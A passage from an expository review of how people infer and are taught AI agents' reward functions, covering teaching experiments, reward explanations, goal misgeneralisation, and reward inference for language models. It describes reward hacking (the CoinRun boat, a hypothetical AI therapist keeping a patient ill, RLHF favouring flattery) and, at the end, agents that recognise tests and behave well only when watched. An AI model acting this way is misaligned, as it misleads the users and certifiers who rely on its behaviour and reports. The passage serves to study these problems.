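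Narayan points out that the control group gave fewer optimal answers on the second test, a day later, while both other groups gave more. But these differences were not significant either (p = 0.59 for optimal answers and p = 0.23 for regret), and only 8 of the 13 people who had explained their own answers came back. Narayan writes in the abstract that the findings suggest better retention, which is too strong for a study of this size. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need 20 to 40 people per group.

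The written explanations are more informative. Two people sorted 363 of them into types and agreed on 78% of those they both read. The most common type referred to the features and their costs, as one would expect from someone inferring a reward function. It was the main type for 15 of the 25 people who had to give explanations. Only two people mainly described copying, one of whom wrote "I simply followed the demonstration I was given previously".

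Everyone in the two groups had to give these explanations, so they cover more people's reasoning than the optional comments in the 2021 study. People who reasoned about rewards mostly did better on the tests, although this may be because more able participants were better at both predicting and explaining. Asking for a reason may also have encouraged people to think about rewards when they would otherwise have copied.

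### Letting the learner ask

A learner may be able to identify what confuses her better than a program can. Qian and Unhelkar (2022), in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, let people set up a situation on screen and ask what the robot would do there. Each answer showed a single action, and participants could use up to 25 examples to learn about each robot.

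The researchers compared three ways of using this allowance. With direct teaching, a program chose all the examples using Huang and colleagues' method. With custom teaching, the learner requested all of them. With hybrid teaching, she could divide the allowance between her own requests and sequences of five actions chosen by a program. This program represented her beliefs as probabilities over a few dozen possible reward functions and simulated the effect of different sequences before choosing one. It also gave her quizzes but did not mark them. She could check an answer by requesting the corresponding example.

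Each of 24 participants learned about three simulated robots, with a different kind of teaching for each. A rescue robot had to complete tasks in a fixed order, such as putting out a fire before picking up a patient. A navigation robot went to the nearest odd-numbered door, and a recycling robot picked items off a conveyor belt. Participants then predicted each robot's action in 20 situations and ranked its possible objectives.

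Participants predicted 75% of the actions correctly on average. Average scores were higher with hybrid teaching than with direct teaching for all three robots, and the difference was largest for the recycling robot (90% compared with 68%). Custom teaching did about as well as hybrid teaching. But only eight people learned about each robot in each way, and the kind of teaching had no significant overall effect on predictions (p = 0.17) or on people's understanding of the robot's objectives (p = 0.22). Even if hybrid teaching does work better than direct teaching, the learner's questions may not be the reason, because the two also used different programs to choose examples.

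People did like being able to request examples. The type of teaching significantly affected how they rated the learning experience (p = 0.049), and three-quarters wanted both kinds of example and control over how many of each they received. One participant said that requesting examples let them test hunches about the robot's priorities.

Many people found the navigation robot the hardest to understand, although it had only 400 possible states, compared with about 80,000 for the recycling robot. Qian and Unhelkar suggest that its behaviour was less intuitive because it could drive backwards when people expected it to turn round. A learner can ask about odd behaviour she has noticed, but not about a feature she doesn't know exists. For example, someone who has never seen the delivery robot near a recharging station may not think to include one in a question. A program that has access to the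 reward function can make sure the lesson covers such features.

### Teaching several people at once

In a group, one demonstration may be too easy for some people and too hard for others. Jayaraman, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Robot Minds*, give the example of an emergency team building shelters after an earthquake with a robot that fetches supplies. The team needs to know how far out of its way the robot will go to avoid rubble and when it will stop to recharge, but there may not be time to teach each person separately.

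Their method keeps a particle filter for each person and can combine the group's beliefs in two ways. The common belief contains the reward functions that fit everyone's answers, while the joint belief contains those that fit at least one person's. Suppose one person's answers imply that rubble carries the same penalty as two to four actions, and another's imply three to eight. The common belief is three to four, and the joint belief is two to eight. If no reward function fits everyone's answers, the program calculates the common belief without the people whose answers conflict with the majority's.

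Jayaraman and his co-authors tested the method on 300 simulated teams of three, with different mixes of novice and proficient learners. They based both kinds of learner on data from participants in an earlier study. Proficient learners drew more reliable conclusions from each demonstration, and both kinds improved with feedback. The program chose demonstrations for the common belief, the joint belief, the person who knew least or the person who knew most. It moved on to the next limit only when everyone had learned the current one. For comparison, it also taught some teams one person at a time.

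Group teaching took an average of 7.67 rounds of demonstrations, tests and feedback, compared with 17.13 when the program taught each person separately. The teams' final knowledge did not differ significantly between the two methods. If the 17.13 rounds cover all three people, as they seem to, each person needed only about 5.7 rounds alone. In that case, group teaching saves the teacher time but keeps the average learner in lessons longer, because she has to wait for the others.

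The choice of whose beliefs the program used had no significant overall effect on the number of rounds (p = 0.74) or the team's final knowledge (p = 0.16). It did affect final knowledge in teams of equal ability. Teams of novices learned more when the program chose demonstrations for one person, and teams of proficient learners did better when it used a combined belief. The differences were not significant in mixed teams, although the choice might be expected to matter most there.

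The simulated learners updated their beliefs with nearly the same particle filter that the program used to track them, so the program's model fit them better than it would fit real people. They also didn't talk to one another, whereas a real team could discuss why the robot had gone around the rubble. *Adaptive group machine teaching for human group inverse reinforcement learning* (Jayaraman, Steinfeld and colleagues, 2023) had described differences in people's knowledge as an obstacle to personalising lessons for a group. The 2024 simulations varied how well the learners learned but gave them all similar starting knowledge. An engineer who has worked with the robot for a year and a volunteer who has just arrived would differ in both learning ability and starting knowledge.

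## Stating the reward in numbers or words instead of showing it

The robot's reward function in the delivery game fits on one line: −3 for a patch of mud, +3.5 for recharging and −1 for each action. The full lesson used a median of 11 demonstrations and tests to teach it. If the robot displayed these numbers instead, an observer wouldn't have to infer them, and she would learn the reward for recharging without seeing a station. But the numbers don't show the robot's routes, so she would still have to work out what it will do.

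### What the reader still has to do

With one patch of mud, she only has to compare 3 with the number of extra actions. Planning gets harder when choices interact. Suppose a street has two patches of mud and a recharging station. Going round either patch alone adds four actions, and so does visiting the station, so each detour loses reward on its own. A reader who considers the features one at a time will reject all three detours and miss a better route, a single loop that avoids both patches and passes the station. The loop adds only eight actions, saves 6 points of mud penalties and earns 3.5 for recharging, for a net gain of 1.5.

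Even the people who choose a reward function can fail to predict the behavior it will produce. In 2016, OpenAI described an agent it had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers had assumed an agent collecting points would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored about 20% more than human players on average.

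The scoring rule was simple, but to foresee the circling, the researchers would have had to consider how quickly the targets reappeared and compare the score for a lap of the lagoon with the score for a lap of the course. The behaviour is obvious from a few seconds of video. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, use Eliezer Yudkowsky's term "unforeseen instantiation" for people's inability to anticipate every situation an agent may face.

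### Six kinds of explanation

Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, planned a comparison of six ways to explain a reward function. Three describe the features and three show behaviour. Applied to the delivery robot, they would look like this:

| Kind of explanation | What the observer receives |
|---|---|
| Direct reward | Every feature and its weight |
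| Feature subset | Only the most important features, such as mud and recharging |
| Abstraction | Broader features, such as "rough ground" for mud, gravel and wet grass |
| Whole routes | The best and the worst route on a street |
| Policy summary | Clips of the states where the choice of action matters most |
| Reward decomposition | How much each feature contributes to the value of an action |

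The researchers expected descriptions of features to work better in simple settings and displays of behaviour to work better in complex ones. They planned to use a grid world, a lunar-landing game and a task with threats and waypoints. Some people would do that last task while also monitoring another robot.

According to Lee, Sanneman and Shah's *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) used two tasks, a grid world and one with waypoints. Reward functions with more features increased people's workload and reduced their understanding. Direct reward information was effective however many features there were, contrary to the expectation that showing behaviour would work better in complex settings. But full or nearly full information came with a higher workload. Abstractions supported understanding better than anything except direct information.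 With many features, they also reduced workload, and people rated them more favourably.

### Knowing the weights and predicting the route

Whether direct information works best may depend on how researchers measure understanding. Sanneman and Shah proposed four tests:

- The observer explains in her own words how the robot decides, and researchers extract the features she mentions and their relative importance.
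- She picks the relevant features from a list that includes irrelevant ones, and gives each a weight.
- She chooses the best of several routes.
- She traces the route she thinks is optimal.

For the two tests about features, the score is the number of items in both the observer's account and the true one, divided by the number in either. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) applies this formula to a ranking of the features. The delivery robot's weights, ordered by size, rank recharging first, mud second and actions third, which makes three pairwise comparisons. An observer who ranks mud first and recharging second gets two of the three right. Together, her list and the true list contain four different comparisons, so she scores 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5.

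The route-tracing test is based on regret. The 2021 version divides the regret by the reward of the best route and subtracts the result from 1. This fails when rewards are negative. If the best route earns −8 and the observer's earns −9, the formula gives her 1.125, which is more than a perfect answer would get. The 2023 version avoids the problem:

score = 1 − (best reward − observer's reward) ÷ (best reward − worst possible reward)

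If the worst possible route earns −28, she now scores 0.95.

Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, tested four such measures on people and ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few quantities underlying a set of scores. The analysis found two such quantities. Feature alignment is how closely a person's features and weights match the agent's, and policy alignment is how closely the resulting behaviour matches. Researchers can use the measures to check what a person has learned about an agent or what an agent has learned about a person.

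Ranking and prediction scores can differ. Suppose an observer thinks the penalty for mud is 1.5 points instead of 3. She ranks all three features correctly, so her ranking score is perfect, but she wrongly expects the robot to go straight through a patch of mud when the detour would add two actions. Someone who has memorised the robot's routes may predict well without being able to rank the features.

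### Leaving out detail

An abstraction makes a reward function easier to take in by discarding some of it, so someone has to decide what to discard. Sanneman and colleagues automated this decision with the information bottleneck, a method that groups situations so as to maximise

information about the reward − β × information about the original features

The number β sets how strongly the method favors a few coarse groups. Suppose the top row of a two-by-two grid has rewards of 1 and 0.8, and the bottom row has −0.6 and −1. If an explanation gives only the average for each row, the mean squared error, which the researchers call distortion, is 0.025. If it gives only the average for each column, the distortion is 0.725. The second explanation is nearly useless, even though it is as complex as the first because both have two groups.

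The researchers showed people coloured maps of a five-by-five grid, with the squares divided into one to eight groups. Some maps grouped squares by reward, while others grouped them by their position across or down the grid, which increased the distortion. Each person saw one map for a grid whose rewards changed smoothly and one for a grid with random rewards. The analysis included 45 people.

Scores fell as distortion rose, with rank correlations of −0.97 and −0.83 for ranking features and −0.63 and −0.68 for tracing routes. Workload rose significantly with complexity on the random grid (0.53) but not on the smooth one (0.23, p = 0.13). In a second experiment, with colours, distortion still predicted how well people ranked features but not how well they planned routes. Ranking may depend more closely on the map's quality because people can almost read the answer off the map, while tracing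 a route also requires planning.

### Numbers against a full lesson

Sanneman and Shah's 2022 results led Lee to compare telling people the reward weights directly with his own method, a full lesson with tests, corrections and remedial demonstrations. He compared three groups of 68 people on the delivery and skateboard games. One group saw a bar graph of the weights with their exact values, then went straight to the final questions. Another took the full lesson without seeing the weights. The third got both. The weights stayed on screen during the tests so that people who had seen them didn't have to remember them.

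| Group | Regret, delivery | Regret, skateboard | Felt understanding, delivery | Felt understanding, skateboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 0.254 | 1.070 | 4.15 | 4.28 |
| Lesson | 0.160 | 0.328 | 4.02 | 3.29 |
| Both | 0.118 | 0.320 | 4.35 | 4.03 |

People who saw only the numbers lost the equivalent of about 1.2 unnecessary actions per test in the delivery game and 1.5 in the skateboard game. People who got both numbers and lessons lost about half an action per test in each game. In the skateboard game, the numbers-only group did significantly worse than either of the other groups (p < 0.001). In the delivery game, it did significantly worse than the group that got both (p = 0.005), but not significantly worse than the lessons-only group (p = 0.08).

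The gap was probably so much wider in the skateboard game because that game took more planning. Its grid had 24 squares, compared with 10 in the delivery game, and whether to fetch the skateboard depends on the whole journey. The number of features can't explain the difference, since it was similar in both games. Lee suggests that weights alone become less adequate as a task gets more complex, and includes size, unfamiliarity and interactions between features among the possible causes. The form of the numbers may also have contributed, since one participant mentioned a "+ 0.825%" change in energy for moving with the skateboard, which is awkward to add up in one's head.

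The ratings are more worrying than the regret. The numbers group rated its understanding of the skateboard game at 4.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, the highest of the three groups, and then did by far the worst on the tests. It also found that game easier to learn than the other groups did. People gave these ratings before the tests, and might have been less confident afterwards. But an engineer decides whether she has learned enough before the robot goes into service, and with only a list of weights, she could easily stop too early.

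Only the groups that took the lesson had practised tracing routes, so practice may account for part of their advantage, but probably not all of it. The demonstrations-only group in Lee's earlier study hadn't practised either, and its regret in the skateboard game was 0.624, well below 1.070. The lesson group's averages match those of the full group in that earlier study, so these are probably the same 68 people, although the thesis describes random assignment to all three groups. If so, the numbers group and the lesson group were recruited at different times. Comparing the numbers group with the group that received both avoids this problem and gives much the same result.

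Adding the numbers to the lesson didn't significantly reduce regret, but it made people feel more attentive and rate each demonstration or test as more helpful (3.77 compared with 3.23). One person wrote that a demonstration had reinforced the importance of a feature. Another already knew to avoid the yellow square and learned nothing from the demonstration.

Lee's and Sanneman and Shah's results may look opposite because they compared the weights with different things. Lee mentions that Sanneman and Shah used HIGHLIGHTS, which shows an agent's most important moments and doesn't test the viewer. Sanneman and Shah also proposed testing people on features and weights, which direct information reveals, whereas Lee scored only routes. If the 2022 study counted those tests equally, as the plan proposed, people who saw the weights had an advantage that is weak evidence of whether they could predict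 a route.

Lee also cites a study in which people saw how a formula predicted the selling prices of flats. Those who saw all the details of a formula with eight features were the worst at working out what it would predict. The task required only multiplication and addition, so too many numbers can be a problem even when no planning is needed.

### What one choice gains and loses

An explanation can do some of the arithmetic for the reader. In reward decomposition, the agent keeps a separate Q-value for each component of its reward, and these add up to the ordinary Q-value. The observer sees them as bars. For the street where a four-action detour around mud passes a recharging station, they would show these values:

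| Choice | Mud | Recharging | Actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | −3 | 0 | −6 | −9 |
| Detour | 0 | +3.5 | −10 | −6.5 |
| Detour minus straight | +3 | +3.5 | −4 | +2.5 |

The last row explains the choice. Neither avoiding the mud nor recharging would justify four extra actions on its own, but together they do. An observer who saw only a demonstration of the detour could not tell which of the two had motivated the robot. An observer who can count the patches and the actions can also work out the weights from the row.

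Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested such bars in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. They split 124 people into four groups and measured how well each person understood an agent playing a simple strategy game. One group saw reward bars, one saw saliency maps (which highlight what the agent is paying attention to), one saw both, and a control group saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the control group. With about 31 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit from the bars alone. The bars may also be hard to interpret for someone who can't tell which object on the screen a predicted reward comes from.

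Reward decomposition must be built into the agent, since an agent trained on a single total reward has no components to show. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Flight Control through Reward Decomposition* describes a controller built this way for a simulated Cessna Citation. A small analysis suggested that it flew about as well as a controller without decomposition.

*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) expresses the same comparison in words. Its method takes the agent's plan, finds alternatives that would do better on one objective, and states what each would make worse. For the delivery robot, an explanation might read, "Going through the mud would save two actions, but I went round it because that saving is not worth the crossing." In an experiment with a navigating robot, these explanations improved people's understanding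 of the robot's trade-offs and their confidence in that understanding.

Logically, this sentence contains only the inequality that a perfect learner would infer from the detour, but it also gives the alternative route, which a person watching the detour has to think of herself. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of people working with an agent, also favoured counterfactual explanations over decision trees, natural language and similar past cases. However, a contrastive sentence, like a reward bar, covers only one decision.

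### Rewards made from readable features

All these explanations are easier to give if designers choose features that people recognise. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose a procedure that would let non-experts build such a reward function:

1. The designer lists the goals of the task and keeps asking why each one matters. "Avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time", which she can measure as the length of the trip in seconds.
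2. She draws a graph of which measurements cause which, and a program finds the cheapest set that covers the rest. The program counts a measurement as covered if it is in the set or if all its direct causes are covered.
3. She answers questions about which of two imagined outcomes she prefers, and the program works out the weights.

Suppose mud is the only cause of dirty wheels in the graph, and dirty wheels are the only cause of slipping. A reward that lists only mud then covers all three. If rain also causes slipping, the reward has to include rain or slipping too. The shorter list helps an observer because it is less likely to penalise the same thing twice under different names.

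In the third step, each answer rules out some weights, as a demonstration does in strict IRL, and the program chooses each question to split the remaining weights down the middle. Shi and Knox point out that the remaining weights always fit every answer. But because some weights remain whichever answer the designer gives, the program can't detect a mistake, and one wrong answer can permanently rule out the right weights.

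Readable features can also mislead. In one example, Shi and Knox use peak acceleration to measure the goal of avoiding collisions. A passenger who reads that a car minimises peak acceleration will probably think of comfort, and the car could score well by failing to brake for a pedestrian. Two other projects check the finished reward function against people's judgements. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) measures how well the function matches a person's preferences. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein) uses an agent's explanations to verify and correct a reward function that the agent has inferred.

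### Which form suits which observer

The numbers are most useful to the engineer who certifies a delivery robot. She can put them into a planning program and get the best route for any street she can describe, instead of planning it in her head. She can also use the weights to choose tests. If the mud weight is −3, for example, the detours to test are those of two and four actions. She should still watch the robot, because the program considers only the situations she gives it. She should also predict some routes herself, because feeling that she understands is a poor guide to whether she does.

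A passenger doesn't need to calculate a route, so one sentence, such as "this car will give up time to keep its distance", is enough to describe the trade-off she cares about. After a sudden stop, a contrastive explanation can connect that trade-off to the stop. The driver in the next lane can't read either in time and has to rely on how the car moves.

The vacuum owner wants to know how much clutter is too much. She can't calculate that from the reward's weight on the risk of getting stuck, but the manufacturer can, and can state the limit in terms she understands, such as the number of objects on a rug. Two short clips, one on each side of the limit, would show her what it looks like on a floor.

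People supervising robots while doing other work have less attention to spare. Sanneman varied the number of simultaneous tasks, features and agents, and concluded that complete information has to be weighed against the workload it adds. Abstractions were a promising compromise if they suited the task and the user. For a supervisor who only needs to know which robots will avoid rough ground, "rough ground" is a better feature than separate weights for mud, gravel and wet grass. "Rough ground" would be a poor feature if the robots crossed gravel freely and avoided only mud.

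## When the agent's real objective is unknown or complex

An engineer must know a delivery robot's reward weights before she can display them or choose demonstrations that teach them. If the robot plans its routes using a hand-written reward function, she can look the weights up. But many agents learn by trial and error. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, and the finished agent need not contain the reward function in any form. The engineer knows what the training rewarded, but the agent may pursue a different objective on a street it has never seen.

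### Running past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

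This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its training rewarded. The reward function contained no mistake, but running to the right-hand end earned exactly as much as seeking the coin in every training level, and it was apparently easier to learn.

An agent's success rate may not show whether it is pursuing the intended goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper about a possible remedy, an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than because it sometimes sought the coin.

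More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But in a maze where a mouse had to find cheese, Langosco's group had to spread the cheese over quite a large region before the agent stopped relying on the cheese's usual location. The amount of variety that works in one game may therefore not be enough in another.

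### Why familiar levels cannot expose the difference

Suppose an observer wants to know whether an agent seeks the coin, seeks the wall at the end of the level, or just moves right. She can compare what each goal predicts:

| Level | Seeks the coin | Seeks the end wall | Moves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin beside the end wall | Runs to the wall | Runs to the wall | Runs to the wall |
| Coin on a ledge off the route | Climbs to the coin | Runs to the wall | Runs to the wall |
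| Coin on a ledge, end wall that lets the agent through | Climbs to the coin | Stops at the wall | Runs through the wall |

The first row describes every training level. All three goals make the same behaviour equally likely there, so under Bayes' rule her belief doesn't change, even after a thousand demonstrations. Set Cover Optimal Teaching wouldn't help her, because it starts from the true reward function. She would learn the reward for the coin and make the wrong prediction in the second row.

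The coin's position matters even in a new level. Suppose an agent that ignores coins still runs into them 55% of the time, and one that seeks them collects them 95% of the time. Each coin the agent collects favours the coin-seeking explanation by only 1.7 to 1, while each coin it misses favours the other explanation by 9 to 1. The observer learns most from levels where the coin is easy to reach but out of the way.

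Langosco and colleagues built the level in the third row. The agent reached the permeable wall 114 times and ran straight through it every time. But its critic, the part that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The critic had learned to value the wall, while the part that chooses actions had learned to move right. Critical states and HIGHLIGHTS both select scenes using estimates of future reward, so a film of this agent could emphasise the wall, which has little to do with how the agent acts.

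To build such levels, someone has to think of the alternative goals first. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a way to search for such levels during training. Suppose the coin is off the route in one level in a thousand. An agent that always runs right loses 10 points there and nothing elsewhere. That averages 0.01 points per level, a loss so small that training may not correct it. If training instead tries to reduce the agent's largest regret, that one level counts for the full 10 points. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when an agent approximately maximises its average reward but not when it minimises its worst expected regret. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than random variation of the levels, though they didn't always find the policy that minimises worst expected regret. They also depend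 on a generator that can produce the revealing levels.

### Goals left over from earlier training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found some order in the goals that agents pursue in new situations. If those goals were chaotic, an observer could do little except watch the agent constantly. The researchers trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, then trained most of them again with a different object. They tested 298 agents on 276 pairs of objects each, with 100 runs per pair, and recorded which object the agent reached first. The training had not rewarded either choice over the other.

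The choices were mostly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

P(agent reaches A before B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If A is one point ahead of B and B is one point ahead of C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the rest. An observer can therefore measure what such an agent pursues by giving it choices, even if its training reward doesn't determine what it pursues.

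Goals from the first round of training often survived the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises the values of its features until their total reaches a fixed level. Suppose that level is 2 and all features are equally easy to learn:

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond | Red cross | Red diamond |
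|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Red diamond only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

In the last row, red already has a value of 1 when the second round begins. The red diamond therefore needs only one more point, which red and diamond share. The agent then prefers the red cross, although its latest training rewarded only red diamonds. An engineer who saw only the second round would have no reason to expect this.

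The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others and some to be confused with each other. With 57 shared settings, it described all 298 agents better than the alternatives Brown and Young tried. When they fitted it to agents with one round of training, it predicted the choices of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so order probably matters less than it might seem from my simplified figures.

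It is less clear how far the findings extend, because each agent was trained only once and all used the same kind of network in the same kind of maze. Shape usually affected these agents' choices more than colour did. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem or a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. An engineer would have to test her own agent instead of relying on a general rule about which features matter.

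### Treating means as ends

Langosco's group also trained an agent to open chests with keys. Only opening a chest earned reward, and there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It had learned to treat collecting keys as a goal, rather than only as a means of opening chests.

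An observer who infers a reward function from an agent's choices can mistake a means for an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them but choose them to be healthy. If she dislikes them, an assistant that infers she likes them will cook more vegetables when it should be looking for a healthier ice cream.

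Their main example has three states. The agent waits in a common state, passes through a preparatory state that costs 1 point, reaches a goal that earns a large reward, and then returns to the common state. If the goal earns 20 points and each attempt to leave the common state has a 1 in 15 chance of succeeding, an agent that always tries to move on earns 19 points every 17 steps on average, or about 1.1 per step.

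Now suppose the designer's reward function mistakenly gives 2 points for the preparatory state. Under this function, the full cycle earns about 1.3 points per step, while staying in the preparatory state earns 2. The agent therefore stays there forever and loses 1 point per step under the true reward function, which is the worst possible result.

The mistake can be small. The value of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from there on, and the preparatory state has a high value because the goal comes next. With these numbers, a reward function that is 87% true reward and 13% value traps the agent. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed proportion of value, however small, traps the agent if the goal gives a large enough reward and the agent can return to it rarely enough.

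Ordinary methods of learning a reward from people's choices can mix means with ends. People choose things partly for what they lead to, but the methods usually assume that a choice reflects only the reward on display. In one setting that Marklund and colleagues analyse, where people compare single steps, the learned reward function is the value function plus a constant. They also describe an agent that played the game Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward function. It climbed to the top rung of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. In one of their hypothetical cases, an AI therapist keeps giving a patient easy exercises because a cured patient would stop coming.

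The delivery robot in earlier examples has the same weakness. It earns 3.5 points for recharging and loses 1 for each action. If it could recharge without limit, it could step off the station and back on to gain a net 1.5 points each time, and it would never deliver the package. An observer who saw only single-use stations would probably assume that the robot recharges in order to finish its deliveries. She could check by offering a station to a robot that already has plenty of power. If the robot still detours to it, recharging is a goal in itself.

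### Whether the agent has a goal at all

A badly trained agent may have no stable goal, in which case a reward function inferred from its behaviour would be misleading. Langosco and colleagues test for this with Bayes' rule. They compare how probable a run would be if the agent were pursuing some goal, averaged over possible goals, with how probable it would be if the agent were a "device" that follows some fixed rule. In a small grid world, an agent that headed for the wrong place was millions of times more likely to be a goal-seeker than a device. An agent that got stuck after the researchers moved its starting point had only a 7% probability of being a goal-seeker. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger worlds, and someone has to specify the possible goals and rules beforehand.

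An observer can also misread an agent that is still learning. If a delivery robot hasn't yet discovered a short detour around the mud, it will go through it, and an observer may conclude that the robot hardly minds mud. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on inferring rewards from imperfect behaviour assumed that the agent's policy was fixed. The observer can allow for learning by giving later runs more weight, or by checking whether the robot changes its route after seeing the detour.

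### Inferring a language model's reward

Observers can also try to explain a language model's choices. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a word or part of a word. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and training then adjusts the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Companies rarely publish their reward models, so an outside auditor would have to infer the reward from the language model's answers.

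Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried this on two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They first used RLHF to make the models less toxic, so they knew the true reward. They then looked for a reward function that scored non-toxic sentences above toxic ones. The function was a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal representation of a sentence. They used 1,500 sentences to learn the weights and 500 to test them.

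The recovered reward functions classified 84.15% of the test sentences correctly for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one. These scores are limited evidence about the models' objectives because the researchers had already labelled the sentences as toxic or non-toxic, so the method could have learned to recognise toxicity without recovering what RLHF had taught the models. The recovered functions also did slightly better than the true reward on this test, so they can't be exact copies of it.

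The researchers also trained new models with the recovered rewards:

| Model | Toxic answers before RLHF | With the original reward | With the recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

The recovered reward was about as effective as the original for the smaller model. Neither reward made much difference for the larger model, so their similar results there are little evidence that the recovered reward works as well as the original.

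Much of the ambiguity remained. The method produced one reward function in each of 60 training rounds, and Joselowitz and colleagues compared eight that classified sentences about equally well. Some mainly penalised toxic sentences, and others mainly rewarded non-toxic ones. The researchers see this variety as useful because it reflects different human preferences. But an auditor wants to know what one particular model will do, and these functions could predict different answers when avoiding toxicity conflicts with being helpful.

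In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) assign a probability to each possible reward function instead of choosing one. Further rounds of evidence narrow the range of plausible functions, and the method flags unfamiliar prompts where the inferred reward is too uncertain to trust. They tested it on a model trained to be less toxic and on preferences for helpful answers. They report that training with the refined reward reduced toxicity about as much as training with the true one. Several of the same researchers worked on both papers, so an independent test would be valuable.

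*Learning from Failures* (2025) narrows the range of possible reward functions by concentrating on pairs of answers that a reward model ranks wrongly or with little confidence. These pairs are more informative because an easy comparison fits almost any reward function. Similarly, an agent's choice to take a detour around mud reveals more about its reward function when the detour is only slightly better than the mud.

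*IR³* (2026) compares a model with an earlier version of itself. It assumes that an answer's reward, apart from a constant for each prompt, is the logarithm of the factor by which training has multiplied that answer's probability. Suppose a model used to flatter the user in 5% of its answers to a question and correct her in 20%, and now does each 40% of the time. Flattery has become eight times as probable and correction twice as probable, giving rewards of 2.1 and 0.7. The comparison indicates that training favoured flattery over correction, even though the two are now equally common. The paper uses this approach to look for reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its designers didn't intend.

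Comparing an agent's versions from before and after training can miss a goal that the earlier version already had, because an answer that was common in both gets little weight. Brown and Young's agents often kept such goals. An auditor would need to compare several stages of training, and outsiders seldom have access to the early ones.

A recovered reward is also of little use to a person who can't read it. Joselowitz and colleagues say that a weighted sum is interpretable because each feature has a clear meaning, but the numbers inside a language model are unlabelled. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the reward function as a program, which people can inspect and test. The paper reports accurate rewards for simulated robots, grid-world tasks and tasks on an Android phone. A reader still has to work out what behaviour the program would produce, which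 may be as hard as with a list of weights.

These methods seem better suited to answering narrow questions than to recovering a model's entire objective. For example, an auditor might ask whether training has made flattery more rewarding than accuracy, then check the answer on new prompts.

### Selected demonstrations and recognised tests

Suppose a company that sells delivery robots shows a certifier ten runs, all with two-action detours around mud. Every run is genuine, but the certifier may overgeneralise and believe that the robot always avoids mud. People also overgeneralised in Huang and colleagues' study of simulated cars.

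A perfect learner would not make that mistake, but she can still be misled unless the robot always acts optimally. If it makes random mistakes, the company can show only those that happened to turn out well. A learner who assumes that a helpful teacher chose the examples is even easier to mislead, because she will treat the absence of exceptions as evidence that there are none. In Huang's experiment with Pong, leaving out an important state had no significant effect on people's trust, so viewers can't be relied on to notice what is missing.

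The best protection is for the certifier to see every run, and to choose the streets herself or draw them at random from the places where the robot will work. If the company chooses, it should at least disclose how many runs it left out.

Choosing the streets is not enough if the agent can recognise a test. Whether the agent is being tested is then a feature of the situation, and that feature has the same value in every demonstration the certifier sees. She can't learn how much it affects the agent, just as she can't learn the weight on recharging from streets without a station. An agent that is careful only during tests will produce the same runs as one that is always careful, however many she watches.

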